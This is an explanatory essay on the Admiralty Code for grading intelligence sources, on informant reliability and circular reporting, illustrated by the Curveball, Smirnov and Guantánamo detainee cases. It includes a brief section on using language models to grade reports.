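At Guantánamo, analysts' doubts about an informant were recorded in his own file but not in the files of the men he accused. Intelligence services have long had a grading system that should prevent this. Whoever collects a report gives it a two-character grade that stays with it, so readers who don't know the source can still see what the collector thought of him. The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed these grades during the Second World War. NATO and many national services now use them, under the name Admiralty Code or NATO system.

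A letter rates the source, and a number rates what he said this time.

| Letter | The source | Number | The claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

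The letter grade depends mostly on the source's track record. In *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, Samet (1975) examined a US Army manual that defined a source's reliability as an estimate of how often his reports turn out to be true. The number grade depends on how likely the claim is, given everything else the service knows. Under a 2003 NATO standard, an officer gives a claim a 1 when a different source has already reported the same thing, and a 5 when it contradicts earlier information or conflicts strongly with the target's usual behaviour.

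Officers are supposed to grade the source's reliability (the letter) separately from the report's credibility (the number), because known liars sometimes tell the truth and honest people sometimes get things wrong. If an officer lets a source's reputation affect both grades, the reader will count that reputation twice. A single blended grade would also hide some of the most important reports. An A5 means that a trusted source has contradicted what the service believes, which might be a mistake or the first warning of a surprise. With a blended grade, it would look like a routine report from a mediocre source.

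A B2 report comes from a source who is usually right and fits what the service already knows, but nobody has confirmed it. An E1 report comes from a source with a bad record, but an officer can act on it because other sources have confirmed it. F6 means that the service has no basis for judging either the source or the claim. The worst grade is E5, even though F and 6 come last on their scales. An anonymous first-time caller who accuses a man nobody has heard of should get F6, whether the caller is an honest witness or a neighbour with a grudge.

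### Grading one tip

Suppose an army pays a garage owner $50 for a useful tip and $500 for one about explosives. He has given ten tips to his handler, the officer who meets him. Soldiers checked eight of them, and seven were right. The garage owner now reports that a local pharmacist keeps detonators in his back room.

The handler first chooses the letter, which rates the source. He gives the garage owner a B because seven of his eight checked tips were right. The two tips nobody checked shouldn't count either way. The handler also asks how the garage owner knows about the box, and he says he saw it himself, so the B stands. If he had heard about it from a cousin who delivers to the pharmacy, the handler would have to rate the cousin instead, and the letter would be F because the army has never dealt with the cousin.

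The handler chooses the number by trying to ignore who made the claim and checking it against what else the army knows. A patrol found similar detonators two streets away last month, but nothing connects the pharmacist with the insurgents. The claim is plausible but has almost no support, so the handler gives it a 3 and sends the report to headquarters as B3.

Two days later an anonymous caller also names the pharmacist. If the caller saw the box himself, the handler should grade the report 1, but if the garage owner asked his brother to call, the grade should stay at 3. The handler can change the grade to 1 only if he knows that the caller didn't get the story from the garage owner.

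The garage owner also owes the pharmacist money, and this tip will earn him ten times his usual fee. If the handler knows about the debt, he can mention it in his remarks or quietly lower the letter to C. But the grade itself doesn't record motive, so an analyst at headquarters can't tell from a B3 alone whether the source had something to gain.

### What officers read into the grades

In practice, officers have used far fewer than 36 grades. Samet describes an Army field exercise, studied by Baker, McKendry and Mace in 1968, where fewer than half of the reports carried a grade. Of the grades given, 74% were B2, and 87% paired a letter with the number in the same position, such as A1 or C3. Some matching is natural, since good sources tend to bring true reports. But if three in four graded reports are B2, the grade does little to help a reader choose between them. In a follow-up, officers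 on an intelligence course disagreed with their instructors about 15% of the time on the letter and 49% of the time on the number. Giving them a flow chart of simple questions didn't improve their ratings.

Samet wanted to know what officers understood by a grade once they received it. He tested 37 Army captains who were about to finish the intelligence officers' career course, in two sessions two weeks apart. In one task, they imagined a report that the enemy would attack their camp the next day, and gave the chance that the attack would come if the report carried each combination of A to E and 1 to 5. Their average answers were as follows:

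| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 96% | 92% | 87% | 81% | 75% |
| **2** | 86% | 81% | 74% | 64% | 56% |
| **3** | 74% | 67% | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| **4** | 55% | 48% | 42% | 32% | 24% |
| **5** | 38% | 31% | 25% | 19% | 14% |

The captains gave the number much more weight than the letter. A one-step drop in the number lowered their estimate about as much as a two-step drop in the letter. In another task, they learned that the enemy would attack one of two camps, and chose between a report with the better letter and a report with the better number. They chose the report with the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second. When asked which grade they would keep if they could have only one, 35 of the 37 chose the number.

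The captains disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. When Samet showed them a letter alone, one took "not usually reliable" to mean a 15% chance that the report was true, and another took it to mean 70%. They largely agreed on the order of the grades but not on the probability each one implied. An officer deciding whether to raid the pharmacy needs that probability, because a raid that makes sense at 70% may be reckless at 15%. Individual captains were not very consistent either. When a captain's choices between the two camps are compared with the probabilities he assigned, about a third of the comparisons are ties or contradictions.

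Only ten of the captains treated the two scales as independent, as the manual required, and 24 said they couldn't truly separate the two judgments. Most blamed any problems on officers' inability to use the scales, not on the scales themselves. Sixteen of the captains had no experience with the grades before the course. Samet had also excluded another 12 participants for incoherent answers, so the full group would probably have done worse.

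His percentages also show only what officers believed. Nobody in the study checked whether 67% of real B3 reports were true. To find out, a service would have to investigate a sample of reports at every grade, including reports it had decided to ignore.

### When the letter and the number conflict

The psychologist David Mandel, who chaired a NATO research group on uncertainty in intelligence called SAS-114, later studied with colleagues how analysts handle conflicting grades. In two small experiments with 57 participants in total, they asked each participant twice how likely it was that information with a given grade was accurate. The participants' answers were less consistent when the letter and number clashed, as in A5 or E1, than when they agreed, as in A1 or E5.

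Larger experiments have since cast doubt on that finding. Researchers working with Canada's defence department recruited 74 intelligence analysts, 52 Canadian and 22 British, and then 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States. Each person saw six grades with no report attached. For each grade, they used sliders from 0 to 100 to estimate how accurate, informative and trustworthy the information would be, and how likely they would be to use it. They answered most of these questions twice.

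The researchers suspected that the earlier measure of consistency was biased towards answers close to 0 or 100, which matching grades tend to produce. With a measure that slightly penalised extreme answers, analysts were most consistent on grades that differed moderately, such as A3, and least consistent on matching ones. The earlier data showed much the same pattern when rescored this way. But when the researchers compared grades that should produce similar middling answers, they found some support for the original idea that analysts are less consistent when letter and number conflict, so the question remains unresolved.

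The results are clearer on how people resolve a conflict between the source's grade and the information's grade. The analysts thought E1 information was slightly more likely to be accurate than A5 information, but they rated A5 information as more trustworthy, even though the question was about the information and not the source. The public also rated A5 as more trustworthy, but their accuracy ratings did not differ significantly. So a commander who asks "Is this trustworthy?" may get an answer about the informant's reputation, which would favor an informant with a good record and a private motive. Asking "Is this true?" may get an answer that gives more weight to the claim.

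Samet's captains had seen a far wider gap, giving E1 a 75% chance of being true and A5 only 38%. The wording may explain part of the difference. For the captains, a 1 meant "confirmed by other sources", so it hardly mattered that the person who brought the report was unreliable. On the later participants' scale, 1 meant "completely credible", which gives no reason to believe an unreliable source. The captains were also judging a concrete report of an attack.

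In a 2019 critique, Daniel Irwin and Mandel argued that grading methods of this kind disguise subjective judgments instead of guiding them. A B3 looks like a measurement, but it depends on one officer's idea of what "usually" and "possibly" mean. They recommended giving a numerical probability that the information is accurate, letting collectors and analysts evaluate it together, and reassessing reports when new information arrives. They also listed questions that analysts could routinely ask themselves. Samet had similarly suggested in 1975 that both scales be replaced with one numerical estimate of how likely the report is to be true, based on all the available information, including the source's measured record.

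A number would clear up the confusion over words, but it wouldn't by itself account for the debt to the pharmacist, because an officer can calculate a precise percentage from a man's past reports without ever asking what he wants. Conversation between collectors and analysts would help more with identifying motive, since the handler is often the only person who knows about the debt. It is also the hardest of these fixes to carry out when reports arrive by the thousand.

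Another proposal, *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024), formalizes the grading code and explicitly treats the letter as the officer's trust in the source's honesty.

 

The researcher Benjamin Icard has suggested a smaller grid, in which the officer rates the source as honest, imprecise or dishonest and the content as true, indeterminate or false. This separates sources who lie from those who make honest mistakes, both of whom can get a D under the Admiralty Code. But an officer usually learns that a source is dishonest only after catching him, whereas he can often learn beforehand that the source has something to gain.

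### A good record before the lie that matters

A simple way to score a source's record is:

**score = (true reports + 1) ÷ (true reports + false reports + 2)**

Adding 1 to the number of true tips and 2 to the total gives a newcomer a score of 50% and prevents a single lucky tip from earning 100%. The garage owner, with seven true tips and one false, scores 8/10, or 80%. An informant with twenty true tips and no false ones scores 21/22, or 95%.

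Suppose those twenty tips were about stolen fuel and broken curfews, and the twenty-first is a false accusation that could get a rival killed. The informant's score is at its highest just before he makes that accusation. Even if the army catches the lie, his score falls only to 21/23, or 91%, because the formula gives the accusation the same weight as a tip about fuel.

The formula assumes that every report tests the source equally well. This is reasonable for a thermometer or a careless witness, whose errors don't depend on who would benefit from them, but an informant with a motive can choose which reports to falsify. Twenty accurate tips rule out some kinds of liar, since someone who lied at random half the time would have about a one-in-a-million chance of passing twenty checks. But an informant who tells the truth until a lie is worthwhile produces the same twenty tips as an honest one,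 so the likelihood ratio between the two is 1.

Suppose the formula rates 100 informants at 95%, but only 70 are honest and the other 30 are waiting for a chance to lie about something serious. In a given year, a tenth of the honest informants come across something serious and report it, which makes seven true accusations. The 30 liars each invent one. Of the 37 serious accusations, 30 are false, or 81%, though every source is rated at 95%. These proportions are made up, and a service with few patient liars would do much better, but a service can't learn how many it has from minor tips, however many it receives.

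A handler could keep a separate record of how accurate an informant was when he had about as much to gain from lying as he does now. For most informants that record would be empty. A garage owner, for example, would then be graded B (usually reliable) when he reports on curfew breakers, but F (reliability cannot be judged) when he reports on a man he owes money to.

Alexander Smirnov's case shows how much a long record as an informant can add to a source's credibility. He had been an FBI informant since 2010. In June 2020 he told his handler that executives of Burisma, a Ukrainian energy company, had admitted paying $5 million each to Joe Biden, then a presidential candidate, and his son Hunter, a former Burisma board member. He said the first of these conversations took place in 2015 or 2016, when Biden was vice-president. According to Smirnov's February 2024 federal indictment, his contacts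 with Burisma began only in 2017, after Biden had left office, and were ordinary business dealings.

The indictment also describes messages hostile to Biden that Smirnov sent his handler the month before he made the allegation. The handler therefore had written evidence of a motive. The FBI looked into the claim and closed its assessment in August 2020. When a Republican senator published the FBI's record of the interview in 2023, politicians who believed the allegation cited the source's long service as a reason to take it seriously.

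Investigators then compared the story with Smirnov's messages and travel records, and the dates didn't fit. A similar comparison had exposed Basardah at Guantánamo. Smirnov pleaded guilty in December 2024 to creating a false federal record and to tax offences, and a judge sentenced him to six years the following month. Nobody has published a full account of his earlier reporting, so we can't calculate his score. Still, investigators could use the travel records, but not his ten years of service, to check whether he had met Burisma's executives in 2015.

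### Curveball and the notice that analysts missed

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies said that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The WMD Commission, a presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, reported in 2005 that the agencies had relied almost entirely on one Iraqi, a chemical engineer codenamed Curveball who had gone to Germany.

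German intelligence questioned him and passed the results to Defense HUMINT, the part of the US Defense Department that collected information from human sources. Between January 2000 and September 2001, Defense HUMINT sent out almost 100 reports based on what he said. It made no serious attempt to establish whether he was truthful, and saw its role as passing on information from another service's source. The Germans didn't let American officers question him before the war.

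Under the Admiralty Code, a new, untested source should get an F. But Curveball's claims were detailed, technically plausible and consistent with what analysts already suspected about Iraq, and those qualities can earn a report a 2. Self-interested informants can exploit the number because officers judge a claim partly by how well it fits what the service already believes. A fabricator who guesses those beliefs gets a better number than an honest source who contradicts them. An analyst who then treats the 2 as new evidence for the belief is using the belief to support itself.

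Curveball had said he was present at an accident at one of the plants in 1998. According to information that his family gave investigators after the invasion, he wasn't in Iraq at the time. The CIA recalled his reporting in May 2004. In 2011 he told the Guardian that he had invented the story to bring down Saddam Hussein's government.

The agencies had already caught a second source fabricating. The Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted the US to overthrow Saddam, had introduced American officials to a defector who said that Iraq had decided in 1996 to build mobile laboratories. Defense HUMINT questioned him in February 2002. The CIA and a foreign service soon concluded that he was a fabricator, and in May 2002 Defense HUMINT issued a fabrication notice, a warning to other agencies not to rely on him.

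Defense HUMINT did not recall the report itself, and analysts began using it again in July 2002. It went into the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the agencies' joint assessment of Iraq's weapons. In February 2003 the secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that an Iraqi major who had defected had confirmed the mobile laboratories. The major's claim served as public support for Curveball's, although the agencies had identified the major as a fabricator nine months earlier.

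In this case the source had received the right grade, but it did not reach the people using his claim. An analyst who searches for mobile laboratories will find the original report. Unless someone has attached the notice to that report, the analyst will find the notice only if he thinks to look up the source, and the report probably conceals the source's name.

To recall a bad report properly, a service needs links from every assessment to the reports behind it, and from each report to a stable identifier for its source. The identifier can be a code, so that analysts don't learn who the person is. When the service discovers a fabricator, it can find all his reports, the assessments that cited them and the later assessments that cited those. It can attach a warning to the original reports that appears wherever someone opens them, and tell the people who received the assessments. It also has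 to work out what each conclusion would have been without his reports. If an assessment mentions only "several sources", a search can't show whether he was one of them, and the service has to rely on its analysts' memories.

The same links would let a service lower a report's grade without withdrawing the report. Irwin and Mandel advise reassessing reports, but this helps only if readers who have the old copy receive the new grade.

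### Language models as graders

Grading is slow work, and a language model could read ten years of reports far faster than a handler could. The closest published tests ask models to do related tasks. In one, described in the University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026), researchers scored the output of Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot against the US intelligence community's standards for analysis and compared it with human analysts' work. The models had trouble describing the quality and credibility of sources, expressing uncertainty, and separating facts from assumptions and judgments. They scored best on clear argument, relevance and the analysis of alternatives. An assistant with this profile can produce a persuasive assessment that is weakest in its account of where the information came from.

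Other researchers have asked models to rate news websites, a task closer to choosing the letter grade for a source. Quattrociocchi (2025) compared ratings by Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1, all now superseded, with those of NewsGuard and Media Bias Fact Check, two organisations that rate news outlets by set criteria. The study also examined which features of language influenced the models' ratings. If wording affects the grade, an informant can improve his grade by rewording his reports, alone or with another language model's help.

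Yang and Menczer (2023) warn against relying on models alone to select information. Models have little information about obscure sources, and their mistakes could spread misinformation and suppress good sources. A model may have absorbed a well-known newspaper's reputation in training, but the garage owner has no public reputation, so his reliability letter has to come from the handler's file. Working out the letter is mostly counting, which ordinary software can do.

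A model can help more with the credibility number, because it can compare a tip with far more reports than an officer could remember. If Curveball's travel history had been in the database, a model might have flagged his dates as impossible. It might also have given his report a 2, as a person would, because it agreed with everything else in the database. A basic test would be to show a model first-time tips about unknown people and count how often it answers F6 and how often it guesses.

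There is also no good measure of how often models make things up in this kind of work. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of research on intelligence drawn from public material, found that more than twenty papers named hallucination, in which a model states invented things as fact, as the main concern about reliability. Only one paper had measured it for this work, and it reported a rate of 4% under favourable conditions for a system that looked up documents before answering. The reviewers warn that this figure doesn't carry over to other models, or to document collections that an adversary has contaminated, and they found no standard way of testing for either. A service that lets informants' reports into its database should expect some contamination, because some of those informants will have a reason to lie.

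## How to test whether several reports confirm one another

The handler in the pharmacist's case could treat the anonymous call as confirmation only if the caller hadn't got the story from the garage owner. Evidence corroborates a report if it supports the report and does not come from the same original source.

Suppose the army thinks there is a 5% chance that the pharmacist keeps detonators, which is odds of 1 to 19. Three people then report that he does. Each report has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the three people found out separately, the officer multiplies the odds by 4 three times:

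**1/19 × 4 × 4 × 4 ≈ 3.4, or 77%**

If two of them only heard it from the third, he multiplies once:

**1/19 × 4 ≈ 0.21, or 17%**

The two repeated reports have a ratio of 1, because those people would have passed on the story whether or not it was true.

An officer seldom knows for certain whether reports are independent, and even a small chance of copying makes their agreement much weaker evidence. Suppose a claim starts with a 5% chance of being true, and each of three people, acting alone, would report it 40% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. If the three are certainly independent, matching reports raise the probability to 77%. If there is a one in ten chance that two of them are repeating the third, matching reports raise it only to 32%. Three independent people would all make the same false report once in a thousand times, but if two copy the third, it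 would happen one time in ten. So when three people agree on a false claim, copying is the most likely explanation.

### Circular reporting

Circular reporting occurs when one claim appears in several documents and readers count it as several claims. Suppose an army handler reports a tip from his informant, a garage owner. A second agency includes the tip in a summary but leaves out the source to protect him. A third agency cites the summary in a paper, which the handler reads and takes as independent confirmation of the tip. Nobody has lied, but the secrecy that protects informants makes this mistake easy to make. American analysts received almost 100 reports that came from a single informant, code-named Curveball.

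Identical wording is the most easily spotted sign that reports are not independent, since two witnesses rarely choose the same sentence. A shared error is usually better evidence. Two honest witnesses would both put a pharmacy on the right street, so if two reports put it on the same wrong one, one writer probably copied the other. Reports are also not independent if both informants heard the story from the same person, known as a common sub-source. The dates can help reveal copying too, if each new report adds nothing to the one before.

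These signs may all be absent, for example when two brothers agree on an accusation and each tells it in his own words. The surest method is to ask every informant how he knows, trace each answer back to an eyewitness, and count the eyewitnesses instead of the reports.

### Parhat and the claim made three times

American judges had to deal with circular reporting when prisoners at Guantánamo challenged the evidence against them. Huzaifa Parhat, one of the Uighurs held there, had fled China and was living at a Uighur camp in Afghanistan when American bombs destroyed it. He escaped to Pakistan with 17 others, and villagers handed them over to officials, who gave them to the US military.

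A military tribunal called Parhat an enemy combatant, though nobody alleged that he had fought the United States or belonged to al-Qaeda or the Taliban. It did so because a leader of the East Turkistan Islamic Movement, a Uighur independence group, ran the camp. The government said the group was associated with al-Qaeda and the Taliban and was fighting the United States or its allies. Most of the evidence for these claims came from four classified documents, one written at the State Department and three at the Defense Department.

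Writing for a federal appeals court in *Parhat v. Gates*, Judge Merrick Garland (2008) found that the documents could not support the tribunal's decision. They described events as having "reportedly" happened and almost never recorded who had reported them. The government replied that several of the claims were reliable because they appeared in at least three of the documents. Garland quoted a line from Lewis Carroll's *The Hunting of the Snark*, "What I tell you three times is true." Many of the claims were worded identically, which suggested to him that later authors had copied earlier ones and that all the claims might come from a single source.

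For some claims, that source may have been the Chinese government. Parhat's lawyers offered what the court called substantial support for this, though the details are classified. China would be a self-interested informant about Uighurs who oppose its rule. Garland thought other claims might have begun as guesses by Uighur prisoners that report writers turned into certainties by repeating them.

The government also argued that its departments would not have put unreliable claims in intelligence documents. Garland answered that this argument came "perilously close" to treating whatever the government said as true. The court allowed the government to use second-hand evidence, but only in a form, or with enough additional information, that let the tribunal and the court assess its reliability. The tribunal could compare only two of the documents' statements with outside information, and doubted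 both.

The challenge also brought out testimony, from another Uighur's hearing, that the camp was older than Taliban rule. Officials had not shown Parhat's tribunal this testimony, which weakened the claim that the Taliban had provided the camp. The court ordered the government to release Parhat, transfer him or hold a new hearing. The US sent him to Bermuda in June 2009.

### What the checks on Khan's accusers established

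The fullest public account of how an army vetted its informants comes from the case of Shawali Khan, who ran a small oil shop in Kandahar. In the autumn of 2002, three Afghans told US Army intelligence collectors that a cell of Hezb-i-Islami Gulbuddin (HIG), an Afghan armed group, was planning to bomb American vehicles. The court calls them Informants A, B and C. A, who said he was a member of the cell, reported that Khan relayed its radio messages. B reported that Khan hosted the cell's meetings at his shop and had delivered a detonation device. C, an Afghan official, described planned attacks but doesn't name Khan in the published opinions. American forces arrested Khan in mid-November.

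In 2009 the trial judge, John Bates, refused to rely on the three men's reports because the government had not revealed who they were. His refusal followed the rule in Parhat and forced the government to produce more evidence. In March 2010 the collectors swore declarations that named two of the informants, gave the position of the third and explained why they had believed them. The declarations also show that the collectors had no formal way to record a source's reliability, so every report carried the same warning that the source's reliability had "yet to be determined".

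In *Khan v. Obama* (2010), Judge Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted the reports and ruled that Khan's detention was lawful. Judge Garland upheld the decision for the appeals court in *Khan v. Obama* (2011). Both judges gave weight to the collectors' checks. But informant A could have known the cell well and still lied about Khan, so each check should be judged by whether its result would have been different if A had lied about him.

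| What the Americans found | Would they have found it if A knew the cell but lied about Khan? |
|---|---|
| Members of a US patrol confirmed A's detailed account of an attack on them | Yes |
| An explosives expert identified an object A brought in as part of a detonator that few civilians would have | Yes |
| Khan was in his shop on the day and at the time A had predicted | Yes, since many people would know a shopkeeper's hours |
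| Bomb attacks in the area stopped for about two months after the arrest | Perhaps, since A's defection could also have disrupted the cell |
| Searchers reported incriminating items at Khan's home and shop | Much less likely |

The patrol's confirmation and the detonator are good evidence that A knew a bomb-making cell, but they are almost no evidence about Khan. They partly answer his expert witness, a historian who thought it improbable that HIG was operating in Kandahar at all, by showing that somebody was operating there. Bates also reasoned that collectors in life-or-death situations would not act on information they thought unreliable. This shows that the collectors believed A, but not that they were right to believe A.

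Garland treated the informants' detail as a sign of first-hand knowledge, following an earlier case in which a diary's detail had persuaded the court. Sufyian Barhoumi, the prisoner in that case, later argued that a teenager whose writings were unreliable had really written the diary, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2013). Khan's case raises a different problem. A's details may all have been accurate, but most were about radio frequencies, targets and explosives, which a man inside the cell could have supplied no matter who its messenger was.

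Khan told interrogators that corrupt Afghans had lied about him for money. Garland called the idea that A wanted a bounty or revenge "speculation". A had said he wanted to leave the cell because an HIG attack had killed some of his tribesmen, and Garland thought this motive counted against the idea. One collector swore that he did not recall paying an informant, whose name the court blacked out, and the government searched its files and found nothing to support Khan's theory.

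This is weak evidence against a bounty. The collectors apparently learned A's motive from A himself, and the statement about payment is only a failure to remember, more than seven years later. Even without payment, a man who admits to belonging to a bomb-making cell needs the Americans' goodwill. That gives him a reason to name someone, and to name the wrong person if he wants to protect a friend. But if A invented Khan's role, he took a risk, because he could expect the Americans to search the shop.

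Khan's lawyers also argued that A and B were one source. B had heard what he reported from a sub-source, and the collectors suggested in their declarations that the sub-source was A. Garland wrote in a footnote that the lawyers "may be correct" but that the court did not need to decide, because the issue was the reliability of the evidence, not the number of independent sources. More independent sources would strengthen the government's case, but a lack of them would not by itself make the reports unreliable.

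One report with a likelihood ratio of 400 is worth more than three independent reports with ratios of 4 each, which multiply to 64. But if A was B's source, their agreement is no reason to believe either of them. Yet Bates found B reliable because B's information was consistent with A's, then added in a footnote that they might have matched partly because B got the information from A. The published accusation against Khan may therefore come from one man.

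The collectors did not remember C at all, but vouched for him because his report was detailed and matched the others. C also had a sub-source. The collectors were confident that this person was neither A nor B, because they would have noted in the report that they already knew the person. B's report of 9 November casts doubt on this. It had no such note, which the collectors explained by saying they hadn't yet met B's sub-source. Bates found that they had the sequence wrong, and their own reports show that they had been hearing from that sub-source since 29 October. B may have withheld the name. Either way, a missing note doesn't show that C's sub-source was someone new. Khan's lawyers challenged the collectors' account of their practice only in their final brief, and Garland ruled that this was too late.

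That leaves the searches as the main evidence about Khan himself. According to the government, searchers found Arabic notebooks about weapons and terrorist activities, poems by an al-Qaeda leader, music praising the Taliban and a receipt for weapons. Khan told interrogators that he had taken notebooks and a spool of wire from a house that Arabs had abandoned, and that he couldn't read Arabic. He described the wire as the sort you light at one end, which sounds like a fuse. At his hearing he said he did not recognise the items and that Afghans, not Americans, had searched his home.

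The most incriminating items found in the search remain secret. Bates called one of the documents describing them "perhaps the most redacted report in history". He and the appeals judges read the full versions, while Khan's lawyers got only a summary of where the documents came from. Bates wrote that the government's story "corroborates itself", because the search made A's report more credible and A's report made the search more credible. Two pieces of evidence can support each other in this way if they are independent, but outsiders can't judge whether these were.

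### The evidence after Khan lost

Khan went back to Bates with new evidence. Boggs's case brief, *Shawali Khan v. Obama*, describes a major development in which the government stopped relying on any of Khan's own statements, including the admissions that both courts had cited as support for the informants. Bates (2014), in *Khan v. Bush*, still denied the motion on 2 September 2014. The published order contains no reasons because Bates put them in a separate opinion that officials had to review for secrets.

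The government then gave Khan's lawyers more material, and in October they asked Bates to reconsider. In December, before he had ruled, the US sent Khan home to Afghanistan. Bates dismissed the case in *Kahn v. Obama* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2016) because Khan was no longer an American prisoner. He did not weigh the evidence again. Khan accused the government of deliberately withholding helpful evidence until September 2014, but Bates thought it had made a good-faith effort to keep the court and the lawyers informed.

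The New York Times' *Federal Judge Dismisses Lawsuit of Former Guantánamo Detainee* (2016) reports that the government had apparently changed its mind about the credibility of evidence it once kept from Khan's lawyers. The article doesn't identify the evidence, but the full search reports are the obvious candidate because the judges had read them and the lawyers had not. If so, the change affects the only check in the table that Khan's accuser could not easily have passed while lying about him. A lawyer from the Center for Constitutional Rights, who advocates for prisoners, told Courthouse News that the case might have ended differently without the secret evidence. No judge has ruled on the point.

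Khan had practical reasons to want a ruling. JURIST's *Federal judge dismisses lawsuit by former Guantanamo detainee* (2016) reports that he hoped it would help him recover land that the Afghan government had seized after his capture. In February 2015 several news organisations had also published his photograph, wrongly identifying him as an Islamic State recruiter killed in an American air strike. Khan said that Afghan intelligence had supplied the picture, and that the mistake was possible because officials still listed him as having terrorist links as a result of the 2002 accusation.

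### Weak evidence and worthless evidence

Belkacem Bensayah's case was about how much corroboration a single unnamed source needs. Bosnian police arrested him on immigration charges in late 2001, but the authorities suspected him and five other Algerians arrested in Bosnia of plotting to attack the American embassy in Sarajevo. After three months, a Bosnian court ordered the six men released for lack of evidence, but Bosnia handed them over to the US. The direct evidence that Bensayah helped al-Qaeda members travel was a classified document based on an unnamed source. The trial judge refused to rely on that document against the other five men but thought other evidence supported it in Bensayah's case.

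Judge Douglas Ginsburg (2010), writing for the appeals court, disagreed. The supporting evidence was that Bensayah had links to an alleged al-Qaeda operative, had travelled on false passports and had not accounted for his whereabouts in the early 1990s. The government offered no direct evidence that he had communicated with anyone in al-Qaeda. Bensayah said he used false passports because he feared being sent back to Algeria, as an innocent refugee might well do. The gap in his history made him less believable but didn't connect him with al-Qaeda. Ginsburg accepted that two items, each unreliable alone, can sometimes corroborate each other, but these did not, because they were about as likely whether the source was right or wrong.

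Government lawyers often defended such collections of evidence with the mosaic argument, which holds that a judge should weigh the evidence as a whole, as an intelligence analyst does, and not reject it piece by piece. Judge Gladys Kessler addressed this argument in May 2009 in the case of Alla Ali bin Ali Ahmed, a Yemeni seized at a guest house in Pakistan. She wrote that a mosaic is only as persuasive as its tiles and the glue that holds them together. The government's evidence included statements by other prisoners whom she found unreliable, and she ordered Ahmed's release.

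Other judges reached similar conclusions about Basardah, the prison's busiest informant. In December 2009 Judge Ricardo Urbina refused to believe Basardah's claim that Saeed Hatim had operated heavy weapons at the front, because the government's own staff had recorded doubts about Basardah. Urbina ordered Hatim's release, though the appeals court later set the decision aside on other grounds. In January 2009 Judge Richard Leon had freed Mohammed el-Gharani, whom Pakistani forces had seized when he was about 14. Most of the evidence against el-Gharani came from two fellow prisoners, one of whom was Basardah, according to press accounts. One allegation was that el-Gharani had belonged to an al-Qaeda cell in London at a time when he would have been 11.

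Kessler ordered the release of another Yemeni, Mohammed al-Adahi, after finding fault with the government's evidence item by item. The appeals court reversed her in July 2010. Judge Raymond Randolph said she had ignored conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another is true. A fact that proves little alone can matter a great deal when considered with other facts.

Kessler and Randolph were both right about the mathematics. Ten independent items with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would raise a 5% suspicion to 75%. Ten items with a ratio of 1 would leave it at 5%, as would any number of repetitions of a worthless story. Randolph's argument is strongest where the items come from different places, or from the prisoner's own admissions, as some did in al-Adahi's case. It is much weaker for the files in which two or three of the same eight prisoners appear to support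 one another. Conditional probability is also the reason to discount a copied report, since the weight of the second report depends on how likely it was *given* the first.

### Who vouches for the record

An informant's words usually reach a judge through an interpreter, a note-taker and an official who writes the report. In *Latif v. Obama* (2011), Judges Brown, Henderson and Tatel split two to one over whether a court should presume that the official recorded the words accurately. Adnan Latif, a Yemeni, had been seized near the Afghan border in late 2001. An official wrote in an interrogation report that Latif had admitted to training with the Taliban and serving on their front line. Latif said that he had travelled for medical treatment and that the official had misunderstood him or attributed someone else's words to him. The trial judge had found the report too unreliable to justify holding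 him.

Janice Rogers Brown and Karen Henderson overturned that decision. Brown held that courts should presume an official record to be accurate unless the prisoner rebuts it. The presumption covers only whether the official identified the speaker and summarised him correctly, not whether the speaker told the truth. If a soldier recorded the neighbour's accusation against the shopkeeper, the court would presume that the neighbour said it but would still have to decide whether to believe him.

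David Tatel dissented, writing that courts presume tax receipts and court dockets are accurate because they come from open and familiar procedures with a record of reliability. But officials had produced this report in the "fog of war" by a secret method that the judges knew almost nothing about. He thought judges should examine each report without presuming that it was accurate or inaccurate.

The dispute over Latif's report resembles the one over Khan's informant. Brown took the official's correct record of Latif's home town, mother's name and route as a sign that the rest of the report was accurate. These details are good evidence that the official was writing about Latif, but they appear in both versions of his story, so they don't help decide between them. The report also contained a mistake, or at least a confusion. The official wrote that Latif once went to Jordan with a friend who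 needed treatment for an injured hand, but medical records showed that Latif himself had gone there with a head injury.

Brown thought a note-taker could easily have misheard "head" as "hand", but she found it hard to believe that similar slips could have produced a whole account of recruitment, weapons training and service under a named commander. The dissent suggested that officials may have filled gaps with what they expected to hear, so that a charity worker became a recruiter and religious teachers became fighters. Brown's argument is stronger for random slips, but errors that follow the listener's expectations would all support the same story and so look like corroboration.

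### What the right to challenge uncovered, and when

Many of these weaknesses were discovered because someone on the prisoner's side could demand the evidence behind an assertion. Parhat's lawyers pointed to China as a possible source and found the testimony about the age of the camp. Khan's lawyers forced the government to identify its informants, and the sworn accounts that followed showed that two of them might be the same person. Interrogators' opinions of Basardah emerged in other cases.

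These cases took years. Parhat won his ruling about six and a half years after villagers handed him over, under a limited form of review that Congress had created in 2005. The Supreme Court did not rule until June 2008, in *Boumediene v. Bush*, that the prisoners had a constitutional right to challenge their detention before a federal judge. Khan learned who had accused him more than seven years after his arrest, and his lawyers were still receiving new material after almost twelve years. Latif died at Guantánamo in September 2012, nearly eleven years after his capture.

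The right also became harder to use. In *No Hearing Habeas* (2012), Denbeaux and colleagues found that prisoners won 59% of the 34 cases decided before Randolph's opinion in July 2010, but only 8% of the 12 decided after it. The later group is small, and the government may have had stronger evidence in those cases. Still, the appeals court had told trial judges to give more weight to the kind of evidence they had been rejecting.

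### Detecting copies by their mistakes

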